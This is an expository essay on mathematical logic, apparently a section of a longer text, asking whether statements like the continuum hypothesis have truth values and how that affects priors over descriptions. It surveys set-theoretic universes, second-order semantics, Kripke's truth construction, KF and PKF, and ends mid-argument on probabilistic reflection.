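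If descriptions don't have to be programs, it may also be unclear whether they describe anything. In the discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a commenter asked how a prior over descriptions in set theory should treat "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". Dai answered that the description should add to the probability of 0 if the hypothesis is true and to the probability of 1 if it is false, even though we don't know which it is. This answer assumes that the continuum hypothesis has a truth value. If it has none, the description specifies neither 0 nor 1, and whoever sets up the prior has to leave it out.

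## Set theory and second-order logic as the universal language

A prior can give weight to "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" only if its language can state the hypothesis. Mathematicians usually state it in the language of set theory, one of two languages Demski suggested to Dai in 2009 as universal, meaning able to express every meaningful mathematical statement. Demski later argued for second-order logic instead. Both languages can state the continuum hypothesis, but people who use them disagree about whether it has a truth value.

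### Mathematics with one symbol

Apart from variables and logical words, the language of set theory has a single symbol, ∈, for "is a member of". Everything else has to be coded as a set. In the usual coding, 0 is the empty set and each later number is the set of all the numbers before it:

0 = ∅, 1 = {0}, 2 = {0, 1}, 3 = {0, 1, 2}.

"m is less than n" then becomes m ∈ n. The ordered pair (a, b) is the set {{a}, {a, b}}, which determines which item comes first. A function is a set of ordered pairs. The squaring function contains (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on, so "2 squared is 4" becomes the statement that {{2}, {2, 4}} is a member of that function. If we give each sentence a code number, a proof is a function from positions in the proof to code numbers, so statements about what PA proves are also statements about sets.

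De Ceglie (2025), in *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse*, attributes the importance of set theory to its ability to model all of mathematics. Coding mathematics in sets also creates some statements that have nothing to do with ordinary mathematics. For example, 1 ∈ 3 is true in the coding above but false in an older one by Ernst Zermelo, where each number has only the previous number as a member. Benacerraf used this in 1965 to argue that numbers are not really sets. Both codings give every sentence of arithmetic the right truth value, so his argument does not show that set theory leaves anything out.

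On the standard picture, sets form a hierarchy of levels. V₀ is empty, and each later level contains all the subsets of the one before. V₁ to V₅ have 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. V_ω contains every member of the finite levels, and the construction continues through the ordinals. Every set of whole numbers is in V_ω+1, and every set of such sets is in V_ω+2. Since a set of whole numbers can code a real number, the continuum hypothesis is a question about V_ω+2, near the bottom of the hierarchy. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a statement of third-order arithmetic, which deals with numbers, sets of numbers and sets of those sets.

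### Beyond the sets

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of set theory defines truth for all sentences of set theory. This limit applies only to sentences about the whole universe of sets. Each level of the cumulative hierarchy is a set, so set theory can define truth for statements about that level. Statements of arithmetic and the continuum hypothesis can each be expressed as statements about such a level.

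One way to go further is to add classes, collections too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. With strong enough axioms for classes, one can define truth for the original language, but not for sentences about classes. *Bicontextualism for Truth and Sets* (Schmitt, 2025) quotes another objection from the logician George Boolos, who had thought that set theory was already about all collections. If classes are further collections, there should also be collections of classes, then collections of those, each with its own membership relation. Meadows, in *Sets & Supersets*, accepts this and develops a hierarchy of set theories that can always be extended.

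Russell's paradox shows why the process does not end. For any set M, let R be the set of all members of M that are not members of themselves. If R were in M, it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. So R is not in M, and no set contains every set.

The philosopher Michael Dummett called a concept indefinitely extensible if one can use any definite totality of things that fall under it to describe a larger one. "Set" is the standard example. "Formal language" seems to be another because, as Yudkowsky told Dai, no language in a given collection contains the truth predicate for all of them. If so, the idea of a universal language has the same problem as the idea of a set of all sets.

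### Quantifying over everything

It may still be possible to talk about all sets at once. Generality absolutists hold that "every" can range over absolutely everything, while relativists hold that its range is always restricted. Relativists rely mainly on Russell's paradox. If "every set" ranges over a collection M, then the set of all sets in M that are not members of themselves lies outside M, and adding it only gives a larger collection with the same problem.

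Absolutists reply that many ordinary claims need an unrestricted range. "Nothing is a member of the empty set" is supposed to exclude every possible member, not just those in some current range. Schmitt also gives Williamson's argument that a relativist interpreting an ordinary generalisation such as "every donkey brays" has to choose a range that contains every donkey, and that saying the range contains them all requires talking about donkeys without restriction.

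Relativism is also hard to state, since "nobody can quantify over everything" appears to quantify over everything. In *Absolute Generality as a Higher-Order Identity*, Russo suggests that relativists need a way to generalise without quantifiers and defines one using identity between properties.

An absolutist can answer the argument from Russell's paradox by denying that the range of a quantifier is an object. Boolos proposed reading "there are some sets such that…" as talk about many sets at once, with no further object that collects them. This removes the paradox for ranges, but Williamson found a version for interpretations. Suppose interpretations are objects, and let I be the interpretation on which the word F applies to an object o exactly when o is not an interpretation on which F applies to o. Taking o to be I, it follows that on I, F applies to I exactly when it does not.

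To avoid this, absolutists deny that interpretations are objects. Describing the interpretations of a first-order language then takes a second-order language, describing those of a second-order language takes a third-order one, and so on. So even if "every" is unrestricted, the absolutist still has no language that can describe all its own interpretations.

Potentialists hold that any given sets could form a further set, but that this process is never complete. *Strict potentialism in modal mirrors* (2026) develops a version in which intuitionistic logic governs which objects are available together to form a set. This logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Button's *Why are all the sets all the sets?* (2024) argues that the move to potentialism is at best unmotivated.

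Schmitt defends an intermediate view called bicontextualism, which builds on work by his supervisor Lorenzo Rossi. It gives an unrestricted reading to some sentences and a restricted reading to those that generate paradoxes. The set-theoretic version, also the subject of his article *Set-Theoretic Bicontextualism* (2025), evaluates every sentence in the universe of all sets and again in each level V_κ where κ is inaccessible. Inaccessible cardinals are sizes so large that these levels satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. A sentence is an absolute truth if it is true in the whole universe and false in none of these levels. It is a relative truth if it is true in at least one of these levels but is not an absolute truth.

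The axioms of ZFC are absolute truths. "There are at least 36 inaccessible cardinals" is a relative truth, because it is false in the first 36 of these levels and true from the 37th on, assuming there are at least 37 levels. "There are no inaccessible cardinals" is also a relative truth, because it is true in the first level and false in later ones. These two relative truths contradict each other, so a prior cannot assign probability 1 to all absolute and relative truths.

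In Schmitt's classification, the continuum hypothesis is an absolute truth if it is true, and otherwise its negation is, because every level he considers includes V_ω+2. The classification thus assumes that the hypothesis has a truth value. It also needs a third-order language to classify second-order sentences, so it does not provide a universal language.

### Full and Henkin semantics

First-order logic has variables only for objects. Second-order logic also has variables for properties of objects and relations between them, so it can state induction as a single axiom about every property, instead of PA's infinitely many induction axioms.

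The strength of this axiom depends on what X ranges over. In full semantics, X ranges over all subsets of the domain. In Henkin semantics, X ranges over whichever subsets the interpretation specifies. These must include every subset that a formula defines, but may omit others.

Richard Dedekind showed in 1888, in effect, that the full version determines the structure of the numbers. Any structure that satisfies the second-order axioms has a set X of the objects reachable from its zero in finitely many steps. X contains zero and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains everything in the structure. The structure is therefore a copy of the ordinary numbers. On Henkin semantics, X may be missing from the permitted subsets, so structures with extra, unreachable numbers can also satisfy the axioms.

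Full semantics also determines the structure of the real numbers. For set theory, Zermelo proved in 1930 that the second-order axioms determine the hierarchy except for its height. Any two structures that satisfy them are isomorphic, or one is isomorphic to a level of the other. All these structures contain the same V_ω+2 up to isomorphism, so they agree about the continuum hypothesis, although no known proof system for second-order logic settles it from accepted axioms.

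Full semantics gives this precision, but no program can list the sentences that are valid in it, meaning true in every interpretation. Let Q be the second-order axioms of arithmetic joined into one sentence. Since every structure that satisfies Q is a copy of the numbers, a sentence A of arithmetic is true exactly when "if Q, then A" is valid. A program that listed the valid sentences would therefore also list all arithmetical truths, which Gödel's theorem rules out. In Henkin semantics, a program can list the valid sentences, because they are exactly the theorems of a standard deduction system, but the axioms no longer determine the numbers.

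Critics also consider full semantics circular, since it explains the numbers in terms of "all subsets". W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". If someone doubts that "all subsets of the numbers" has a definite meaning, they have no reason to accept that Zermelo's theorem gives the continuum hypothesis a truth value.

### Demski's language of thought

In January 2013, Demski argued that second-order logic is a surprisingly good candidate for a language of thought. He wanted to explain how people can refer specifically to the standard natural numbers, even though every proof system they use can be recast as a first-order theory, which also fits other structures. He had hoped a good theory of truth would explain this, and his own theory had led him to something much like second-order logic.

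His main argument was that second-order logic seems to express every meaningful mathematical statement anyone has come up with. Logics beyond second order are convenient, but he thought they were not essential. A result Jaakko Hintikka published in 1955 supports this, since it shows how to convert any higher-order sentence into a second-order sentence that is valid exactly when the original is.

Demski wanted to leave the range of the property variables open. Reading them as "all the properties we can define now" seemed too narrow, so he proposed something like all the properties anyone might ever conceive of. He expected a constructivist to object that this refers to the properties definable in some maximal logic, and that no such logic exists. He did not claim to have answered this objection, and he adopted full semantics for the rest of the discussion.

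He then had to say what a reasoner should believe about second-order sentences. His 2012 prior searches for contradictions, which is not enough under full semantics, because some sets of sentences are true in no interpretation even though no contradiction can be proved from them. He proposed starting from Henkin semantics, where the first-order method works again, and adding special classes whose members the reasoner can list.

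One such class, NAT, contains 0 and everything reached from it by taking successors. The reasoner checks Goldbach's conjecture on members of NAT and becomes more confident that it holds for all of them. The second-order definition makes the numbers the smallest class that contains 0 and is closed under successors. NAT also has these two properties, so it includes all the numbers, and the reasoner becomes more confident that the conjecture holds for every number. Demski did not find this elegant, because it adds a special kind of class just to get the right probabilities. It also doesn't help with the continuum hypothesis, since nobody can list the real numbers and check them one at a time.

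### The device that decides second-order truth

One question in the discussion below *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* is whether second-order logic can define the answers of Dai's truth box, which in this version prints "true" or "false" for any second-order sentence. By Tarski's theorem, second-order logic should not be able to define them.

Yudkowsky first thought the box reported truths about the universe that contains it. Such a box could not be right about every sentence, because someone could ask it about its own answer to the same question. Dai explained that the box was supposed to judge only sentences of the logic. Yudkowsky then suggested that the box prints "true" for a sentence S if the axioms of second-order set theory, which can be written as one sentence, imply that S holds in every interpretation whose domain is a set.

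Dai tested the definition on the sentence "if ST, then false", which is valid only if ST holds in no interpretation. He took ST to describe the universe of all sets, which is not itself a set. On his view, no set satisfies ST, so the sentence holds in every set and Yudkowsky's box prints "true". Dai's own box prints "false" because ST holds in the universe of all sets.

Yudkowsky replied that some sets may satisfy the axioms too. He concluded that the box's answer depends on which model of set theory it works in. The box prints "true" in one of the smallest models, where no set satisfies ST, and "false" in a larger model where some set does. He suggested that Dai might mean the largest relevant model, but doubted that any axioms could single it out and was not sure he believed in collections too large to be sets.

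By Zermelo's theorem, the sets that satisfy ST are copies of the levels V_κ with κ inaccessible. Dai's example therefore separates the two boxes only if there are no inaccessible cardinals. If there are some, both boxes print "false" when "every set" ranges over all sets. The dispute is about how far the hierarchy of sets extends, which doesn't affect questions about its lower levels. So if full semantics is definite, both boxes give the same answer about the continuum hypothesis.

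### Where truth values might stop

Whether a statement has a truth value is a separate question from whether mathematical objects exist. *Formalism 25* (2025) notes that Gaifman uses "realism" to mean a view about truth values. The following four statements need increasingly strong assumptions.

| Statement | What its truth depends on |
|---|---|
| A given program stops. | One search, which may never end |
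| Goldbach's conjecture (Π1) | One search for a counterexample, which may never end |
| The twin prime conjecture (Π2) | Infinitely many searches, each of which may never end |
| The continuum hypothesis | All sets of real numbers |

A strict finitist accepts only what a finite calculation can settle. "This program stops within a million steps" then has a truth value, but "this program stops" is a problem, because no such calculation shows that the program never stops. David Hilbert held in the 1920s that, from a finitary standpoint, a statement about all numbers is a claim about any particular number we are given, and that it has no meaningful negation. This view is attractive because it never treats an infinite search as completed.

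A finitist cannot say that "PA is consistent" is simply true or false, because it is a Π1 sentence. Finitism also creates a problem for the Solomonoff prior, because the probability it gives to a string depends on which programs ever print that string, and no finite calculation settles this in general. Someone who thinks such questions have no answer can compute approximations to the probability but cannot say that they approach a definite value. Defining the prior therefore already requires assuming that unlimited searches have definite outcomes.

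If Goldbach's conjecture is true or false, it is hard to deny that the twin prime conjecture is too. The twin prime conjecture amounts to infinitely many statements, one for each number, that there is a pair of twin primes beyond it. Checking any one of them is a search like the one for a program's halting time. If each statement is true or false, then either they are all true or at least one is false. Demski had this in mind in 2008 when he described undecidable arithmetical facts as infinite computations. The argument works at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because each quantifier runs through the numbers in order. It does not extend so easily to sets of numbers, since by Cantor's theorem no infinite list can contain all such sets. Demski hoped to go beyond arithmetic and looked for a hierarchy that would cover all mathematical truths.

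Feferman accepted arithmetic but thought the continuum hypothesis might not be a definite problem. In his view, we have a clear idea of the whole numbers but only a vague idea of an arbitrary subset of an infinite set. He proposed using classical logic for what is definite and intuitionistic logic for the rest, so that "A or not A" is a theorem only when there is a reason to treat A as definite.

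Feferman made this precise with a theory called T, which applies ordinary logic to statements about the members of a given set and intuitionistic logic to statements about all sets. T assumes that the real numbers form a set, but not that the subsets of that set form a set. He conjectured that T does not prove "the continuum hypothesis is true or it is not". Michael Rathjen proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2014).

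The theorem shows that Feferman's position is coherent, but a defender of the hypothesis can reject its starting point. If we add to T the assumption that the subsets of the real numbers form a set, the continuum hypothesis becomes a statement about members of given sets, and ordinary logic applies to it. So the theorem gives no reason for someone who finds "all subsets" clear enough to change their mind. *A transcendental view on the continuum* (2015) cites Steel's criticism that taking Feferman's view seriously would mean retreating to a weaker language and giving up good mathematics.

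Koellner also distinguishes arithmetic from the continuum hypothesis. According to *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, he rejects the view that incompatible theories of arithmetic are equally legitimate, but leaves this possibility open from third-order arithmetic upwards. The paper questions whether arithmetic is so secure, citing Harvey Friedman's examples of concrete arithmetical statements whose proofs need large-cardinal axioms. It argues that if we know the standard numbers only through arithmetical truths, and need large cardinals to decide some of those truths, then the numbers are less clear than they seem. But a statement can have a truth value even if we need a strong axiom to find out what it is. If one of Friedman's statements is Π1 and false, then some ordinary natural number is a counterexample, regardless of which large-cardinal axioms we accept.

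### One universe of sets

Gödel thought the continuum hypothesis is true or false even though ZFC does not settle it. He took its independence to show only that the axioms describe the universe of sets incompletely. He expected the hypothesis to be false and hoped new axioms would decide it.

Woodin has looked for such axioms and changed his mind about whether the continuum hypothesis is true. *Mathematical conceptualism* describes his earlier proposal, which makes the hypothesis false. He later proposed the axiom V = Ultimate-L, which makes it true. *Gödel's Program in Set Theory* (2024) explains why. Roughly, the axiom requires any sufficiently simple statement that is true in the universe of sets to hold in one of a family of well-understood models. The continuum hypothesis holds in all of those models. If it were false, its negation would have to hold in one of them, which is impossible.

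One reason to adopt the axiom would be that it fits with the strongest axioms of infinity. Part of Woodin's case concerns HOD, the collection of sets that are definable from ordinals and whose members, members of members and so on are too. As *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026) recounts, he proved that if there is an extendible cardinal, a very large kind of infinity, then HOD is either very close to the universe of all sets or very far from it. His HOD Conjecture is roughly that ZFC proves HOD is close to the universe if an extendible cardinal exists. *The Contingent HOD Dichotomy* (2026) notes that Gabriel Goldberg has since proved the dichotomy from the weaker assumption that there is a strongly compact cardinal.

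*Large cardinals, structural reflection, and the HOD Conjecture* (2024) introduces exacting cardinals, a new kind of large cardinal that threatens this plan. If an exacting cardinal exists, some sets are outside HOD, which contradicts V = Ultimate-L because that axiom implies that every set is in HOD. The paper also shows that if ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one, then the HOD Conjecture and a weak form of the conjecture behind Ultimate-L are both false.

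A supporter of Woodin's axiom can reject exacting cardinals or bet that the combination is inconsistent. Someone who believes in a single universe of sets can also give up the axiom and still hold that the continuum hypothesis has an answer. But the hope was that natural axioms would converge on that answer, and here two axioms with some claim to be natural contradict each other.

### Many universes

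The set theorist Joel David Hamkins thinks that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. The continuum hypothesis is true in some of these universes and false in others. In the passage that *Formalism 25* quotes, he argues that our extensive knowledge of how the hypothesis behaves across these universes already settles the question.

Hamkins's argument relies on Cohen's method of forcing, which adds new sets to a universe. Starting from any universe, one can force the continuum hypothesis to be true or force it to be false. He says set theorists would not accept any axiom that settles the question as obviously true, because they have worked for decades in universes where the opposite answer holds and have found nothing wrong with them.

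Independence alone would not support this view. PA does not settle whether PA is consistent, but a structure in which PA is inconsistent must contain extra numbers, which gives us a reason to dismiss it as unintended. Forcing adds no numbers and leaves every sentence of arithmetic unchanged, so we have no such reason to prefer one of two universes that differ only by forcing. An opponent can still object that if subsets of the numbers can be added to a universe, that universe was missing some. Hamkins answers that subsets can be added to every universe, while an absolutist holds that there is nothing outside the real universe to add.

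Hamkins also allows universes that seem to have extra numbers when viewed from other universes. Even whether a program stops can then vary between universes, since the number of steps it takes to stop may be one of the extra numbers. *Mathematical conceptualism* reports that Woodin also once seemed to suggest that the twin prime conjecture may have no definite truth value if ZFC cannot decide it. The paper describes this as an odd position for someone who believes the axioms of set theory.

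*Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) studies a theory that describes all the universes connected by forcing. The continuum hypothesis is true in some of these universes and false in others. In the larger universe behind them, every set is countable, because for each infinite set some universe contains a one-to-one matching between it and the whole numbers. The larger universe therefore has no uncountable set of real numbers for the hypothesis to be about, and the paper concludes that the theory cannot express the hypothesis from this standpoint.

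*Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2025) questions whether the choice between one universe of sets and many is factual. Each background theory can describe a single universe or reinterpret a multiverse in its own terms, so the choice becomes a practical one about which theory to use. A prior based on set theory would then depend on that choice, much as the Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of machine.

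### Weighing the description

Suppose "0 if the continuum hypothesis holds, otherwise 1" has weight w in a prior over descriptions. For someone who believes in one universe of sets, Dai's answer applies, and all of w belongs either to 0 or to 1. If she does not know which, but thinks the hypothesis is 30% likely, she can estimate the prior's values by using 0.3w for 0 and 0.7w for 1, although the prior itself does not split w.

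Dai compared this uncertainty to not knowing whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. He pointed out that an agent has to decide whether to search for a fast method even if no accepted system can prove that one exists. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on 23 November, but this does not settle P versus NP.

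The analogy holds for someone who thinks both questions have answers, but the two questions differ in their practical consequences. P = NP is a Σ2 sentence of arithmetic, since it says that some program solves every case within a certain time limit. It has a truth value for anyone who accepts arithmetic, and if it is true, there is a program to find. Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC lets us prove no new sentences of arithmetic, so a decision that depends only on which programs exist and what they do gives us no reason to choose between the hypothesis and its negation.

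On Feferman's view, the description does not specify a number, so one should leave it out and rescale the other weights. But it is hard to know which descriptions to leave out. Banning every mention of sets of real numbers would also exclude "0 if the continuum hypothesis implies itself, otherwise 1", which clearly specifies 0. One could instead admit a description once T proves that its condition is either true or false. A program can eventually find each description that qualifies, but it can't in general tell which descriptions never will. A strict finitist would exclude far more, including "0 if Goldbach's conjecture holds, otherwise 1", at least until someone proves or refutes the conjecture.

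On Hamkins's view, the description has the value 0 in some universes and 1 in others. One could divide w between the two values, but that would require a probability for each kind of universe, and forcing leads from either kind to the other but doesn't provide these probabilities. One could also use a different prior for each universe, or leave the description out.

For this one description, the choice changes the probabilities by only about w, but for infinite sequences it can matter much more. One can ask whether any size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the set of all their subsets, then ask the same question about the next infinite size, and the next. Let the nth digit of a sequence be 1 if the answer to the nth question is no, and 0 if it is yes. A theorem William Easton published in 1970 implies that forcing can produce any pattern of answers. If there is one true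 universe of sets, this short description specifies a single sequence, and a prior that includes the description will predict that sequence with a bounded total loss. If there are many universes, the same description can specify any sequence of 0s and 1s, depending on the universe.

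## Languages that contain their own truth predicate

In 2009, Demski named set theory, second-order logic and Kripke's theory of truth as candidates for a universal language. Only Kripke's theory, published in 1975, has a truth predicate for its own sentences. It can have one because it leaves some sentences neither true nor false.

ZFC has infinitely many axioms, so nobody can assert them all by joining them with "and". Meadows, in *Truth & Paradox*, notes that a truth predicate lets one assert them all by saying that every axiom of ZFC is true. Banning self-reference would be a poor way to avoid the liar paradox. Halbach (2017), in *Truth & Paradox*, points out that many self-referential sentences are harmless, such as one about how often the letter "c" occurs in it. The diagonal lemma also produces self-reference without any word like "this".

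### Kripke's construction

The construction adds a symbol T, read as "is true", to the language of arithmetic. T can apply to the code number of any sentence, including sentences that contain T. The arithmetical symbols keep their usual meaning, but T starts with no interpretation, and the construction fills it in by stages.

While T is incomplete, a sentence can be true, false or neither. Kripke allowed several ways of evaluating compound sentences. *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) uses the one he highlighted, Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic:

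| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | True |
| True | False | False | False | True |
| True | Neither | False | Neither | True |
| False | False | True | False | False |
| False | Neither | True | False | Neither |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

A compound sentence has a value whenever the values of its parts determine one. "For all n, A(n)" is true if every instance is true, false if some instance is false, and neither otherwise. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B". *The Modal Logics of Kripke-Feferman Truth* (2020) also covers Kleene's weak tables, where a compound sentence has no value if any of its parts lacks one.

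The construction goes as follows:

1. At stage 0, leave T(x) without a value for every x, and evaluate all sentences with the tables.
2. At stage 1, make T true of every sentence that came out true at stage 0 and false of every sentence that came out false. Leave the other cases open and evaluate all sentences again.
3. Repeat this. After infinitely many stages, pool the results so far and continue through the ordinals.

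| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | True | True | True |
| "0 = 0" is true | Neither | True | True |
| The liar: this sentence is not true | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| The truth-teller: this sentence is true | Neither | Neither | Neither |

"0 = 0" is true by arithmetic alone. "'0 = 0' is true" becomes true one stage later, once T applies to "0 = 0". The liar and the truth-teller never get a value, because each can get one only after T has a value for it, and T can get that value only from the sentence itself.

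Some sentences get a truth value only after infinitely many stages. Let S₀ be "0 = 0", S₁ be "S₀ is true", S₂ be "S₁ is true", and so on. Each Sₙ becomes true at stage n, so "every sentence in this series is true" has no value at any finite stage and becomes true at stage ω.

Under Kleene's tables, filling a gap never changes a value that a sentence already has, so sentences can gain values but never lose them. Since there are only countably many sentences, the process must reach a fixed point, a stage after which nothing changes. At the fixed point, "A is true" has the same value as A for every sentence A.

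There are other fixed points. If T is true or false of the truth-teller from the start, the truth-teller keeps that value. Starting with T empty gives the least fixed point. Every sentence that has a value there has the same value in every other fixed point.

A sentence is grounded if it has a value in the least fixed point. The truth-teller is ungrounded but could consistently be true or false. The liar has no value in any fixed point, because either value would lead to the contradiction in Tarski's proof. Kripke called such sentences paradoxical.

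"This sentence is either true or not true" is ungrounded, but some fixed points make it true and none makes it false. Kripke called a sentence intrinsic if it has a value in some fixed point that conflicts with no other fixed point. James Walsh's talk abstract in the Saul Kripke Center's *Summer Logic Double Feature* describes a modal language he introduced to make Kripke's informal definitions precise. The language can express that a sentence is grounded or paradoxical, but not that it is intrinsic.

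### What Kripke's language can express

Tarski's theorem does not apply to Kripke's language because the theorem's proof assumes that the liar sentence is either true or false. In Kripke's language, the liar sentence and "the liar sentence is true" both lack a truth value, so no contradiction follows. The drawback is that "A or not A" is no longer true for every sentence A.

In return, a single truth predicate can express claims for which Tarski needed a series of languages. At stage 1, T classifies every sentence of arithmetic correctly. "Every theorem of PA is true" therefore gets a value at that stage, although no sentence of arithmetic expresses it.

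Kripke's construction starts from a base language whose sentences already have truth values. If the base is arithmetic, the language still cannot state the continuum hypothesis, because its variables range only over numbers. If the base is set theory with every sentence either true or false, the hypothesis has a truth value at stage 0. The construction therefore separates grounded from ungrounded sentences about truth, but it does not determine which sentences of the base language are meaningful, so it does not answer Demski's question of whether the continuum hypothesis is meaningful.

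The language also cannot describe its own gaps. From outside, we can see that the liar is not true. Inside the language, "the liar is not true" is the liar itself, which has no value. Adding a predicate that is true of exactly the sentences without a value, and false of all others, does not work either. Consider the sentence R, "R is false or has no value":

- If R is true, it is false or has no value.
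- If R is false, "R is false" is true, so R is true.
- If R has no value, "R has no value" is true, so R is true.

All three cases are contradictory, so the language cannot contain such a predicate. Philosophers call this the revenge of the liar. Sikter (2022) objects in *A self-contained theory of truth* that Kripke's approach lets us talk about truth but not define groundedness, so a fundamental kind of undefinability remains.

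### How complex the grounded truths are

The set of grounded truths over arithmetic is Π¹₁-complete. A set is Π¹₁ if one can define it with a formula that begins "for every set of numbers" and continues with an arithmetical condition. It is Π¹₁-complete if a program can also translate questions about membership in any other Π¹₁ set into questions about membership in this one.

The set of grounded truths has a definition of the right form because a sentence is a grounded truth exactly when it belongs to every set of sentences closed under Kripke's rules. For example, such a set contains "A is true" whenever it contains A.

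The proof that it is complete uses infinite trees for which a program can tell which points lie directly below which. For any such tree, the diagonal lemma provides a formula W(n) equivalent to "for every point m directly below n, W(m) is true". W is true at stage 0 of any point with nothing below it, and becomes true of any other point once it is true of every point directly below. If every path down the tree ends, W eventually becomes true of the top point. If some path goes on forever, W never gets a value at any point on that path, including the top, because it can't become true of one point before it is true of the next. Kleene showed that a program can reduce every Π¹₁ question to whether such a tree has no infinite path, and so to whether W is true of its top point.

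The set O of ordinal notations is also Π¹₁-complete, so anyone who could recognise all the grounded truths could recognise all of Turing's notations, and vice versa. The construction reaches its least fixed point at the first ordinal that has no notation in O. *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) proves the same complexity result for the least fixed point of its own variant, provided the starting conditions are definable in arithmetic.

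The grounded truths of Kripke's language form a Π¹₁-complete set, which no program can list, even with a halting oracle. Any sound computable deduction system for the language therefore proves only some of them. Together, the sound systems still prove every grounded truth, because each one can be an axiom of some sound system.

No program can even list axioms that only the least fixed point satisfies when the variables range over the ordinary natural numbers. If one could, a sentence would be a grounded truth exactly when some set satisfied the axioms and contained that sentence. This would define the set of grounded truths in the form "there are sets of numbers such that…", but that set is Π¹₁-complete, and no Π¹₁-complete set has a definition of this form.

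### KF and PKF

Feferman turned Kripke's construction into a deduction system, KF, whose name stands for Kripke and Feferman. KF adds axioms for T to PA and allows induction for formulas that contain T. Here are three typical axioms:

- T applies to "A and B" exactly when it applies to both A and B.
- T applies to "not (A and B)" exactly when it applies to "not A" or to "not B".
- T applies to "A is not true" exactly when it applies to "not A".

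KF has no axiom stating that T applies to "not A" exactly when it does not apply to A. Such an axiom would lead to a contradiction, because the last axiom on the list implies that T applies to the liar exactly when it applies to the liar's negation. But KF's own logic is classical, so KF proves "the liar is true or the liar is not true", even though that sentence has no value in the least fixed point.

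A common version of KF adds the axiom that T never applies to both a sentence and its negation. Suppose T applied to the liar. Since the liar is the sentence "the liar is not true", T would also apply to the liar's negation, contradicting the new axiom. So the liar is not true, which is what the liar states. This version of KF therefore proves both the liar and that the liar is not true.

Someone who trusts this system cannot consistently add that all its theorems are true. Martin Fischer, Leon Horsten and Carlo Nicolai proposed that a trustworthy theory of truth must be consistent with its own reflection principles. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) reports that KF fails this test. Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai instead chose a theory in a non-classical logic, which they could extend by repeated reflection. The process stops producing new theorems at Γ₀, the limit of predicative mathematics.

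In 2006 Halbach and Horsten proposed PKF, a system that uses non-classical logic throughout. In PKF, A and "A is true" are always interchangeable, and the liar is not a theorem. But PKF proves less arithmetic than KF. Logicians measure the strength of such systems by ordinals, which roughly indicate how far a system can prove induction. The ordinal for PA is ε₀. *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (2020) gives φ_ω(0) for PKF and φ_ε₀(0) for KF, where φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … are functions that produce larger and larger ordinals. Both values are well below Γ₀. KF proves the same arithmetic as truth predicates stacked through every level of Tarski's series below ε₀, while PKF only matches a stack through the levels below ω^ω.

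The difference comes from induction. William Reinhardt suggested using KF as a tool and keeping only those sentences A for which KF proves "A is true". *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (2020) compares matched versions of the two systems and shows that the PKF version proves exactly the sentences Reinhardt would keep. *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* presents a non-classical theory, KFL, that is as strong as KF, and reports that Hartry Field achieved the same strength in 2020 by adding to PKF a predicate for sentences that behave classically.

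### Unstable truths and true contradictions

The revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger proposed independently in 1982, keeps two-valued logic. It starts with any guess about which sentences T applies to and evaluates every sentence using that guess. The sentences that come out true become the next guess, and the process repeats through the ordinals. After infinitely many rounds, sentences whose value has stopped changing keep that value.

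The sentence "'0 = 0' is true" may come out false if the first guess is bad, but it is true from the next round on. The truth-teller keeps its value from the first guess, while the liar keeps switching between true and false. A sentence is a stable truth if it eventually stays true whatever the first guess.

The theory cannot express stable truth in its own language. If a predicate applied at every stage to exactly the stable truths, the sentence "this sentence is not stably true" would lead to a contradiction. If the sentence were stably true, it would be false at every stage. If it were not stably true, it would be true at every stage and therefore stably true.

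Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's system FS describes finitely many rounds of revision. A theorem Vann McGee published in 1985 shows that FS is omega-inconsistent, meaning that it proves every instance of some general statement but also refutes the statement itself. Adding the principle that all theorems of FS are true leads to a contradiction, because the truth predicate T would then apply to every instance and therefore to the general statement that FS refutes. FS therefore fails the same test of trustworthiness as KF.

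Graham Priest and other defenders of paraconsistent theories accept that the liar sentence is both true and false. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, because no interpretation makes both A and "not A" true. Paraconsistent logic allows such interpretations, so accepting the liar and its negation does not commit them to 2 + 2 = 5. One version uses Kleene's tables with "both" in place of "neither" and treats "both" as a way of being true. "A or not A" then holds for every sentence, but some ordinary inferences fail. For example, B no longer follows from "A" and "not A, or B", because A may be both true and false while B is only false.

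In this version, it is hard to state that a sentence is true and not also false. "A is true and not false" also holds of the liar, because each half of it is then both true and false. Suppose we add a predicate "only true", and saying that a sentence is "only true" is itself true and not false if the sentence is true and not false, and is otherwise false and not true. Then if "this sentence is not only true" is only true, it is false, and if it is false or both, it is only true.

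### A probability in place of a truth value

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues replaced the truth predicate with a symbol for probability. Their language can express claims about the probability P that the reasoner gives to each of its own sentences. They required P to obey the rules of probability and to satisfy a reflection condition. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

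if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

If the reasoner gives A a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that this probability is between 0.6 and 0.7. Now let G be the sentence "my probability for G is less than 1/2":

- Suppose P(G) is less than 1/2. By the reflection condition, the reasoner is certain that it is less than 1/2. G states exactly this, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction.
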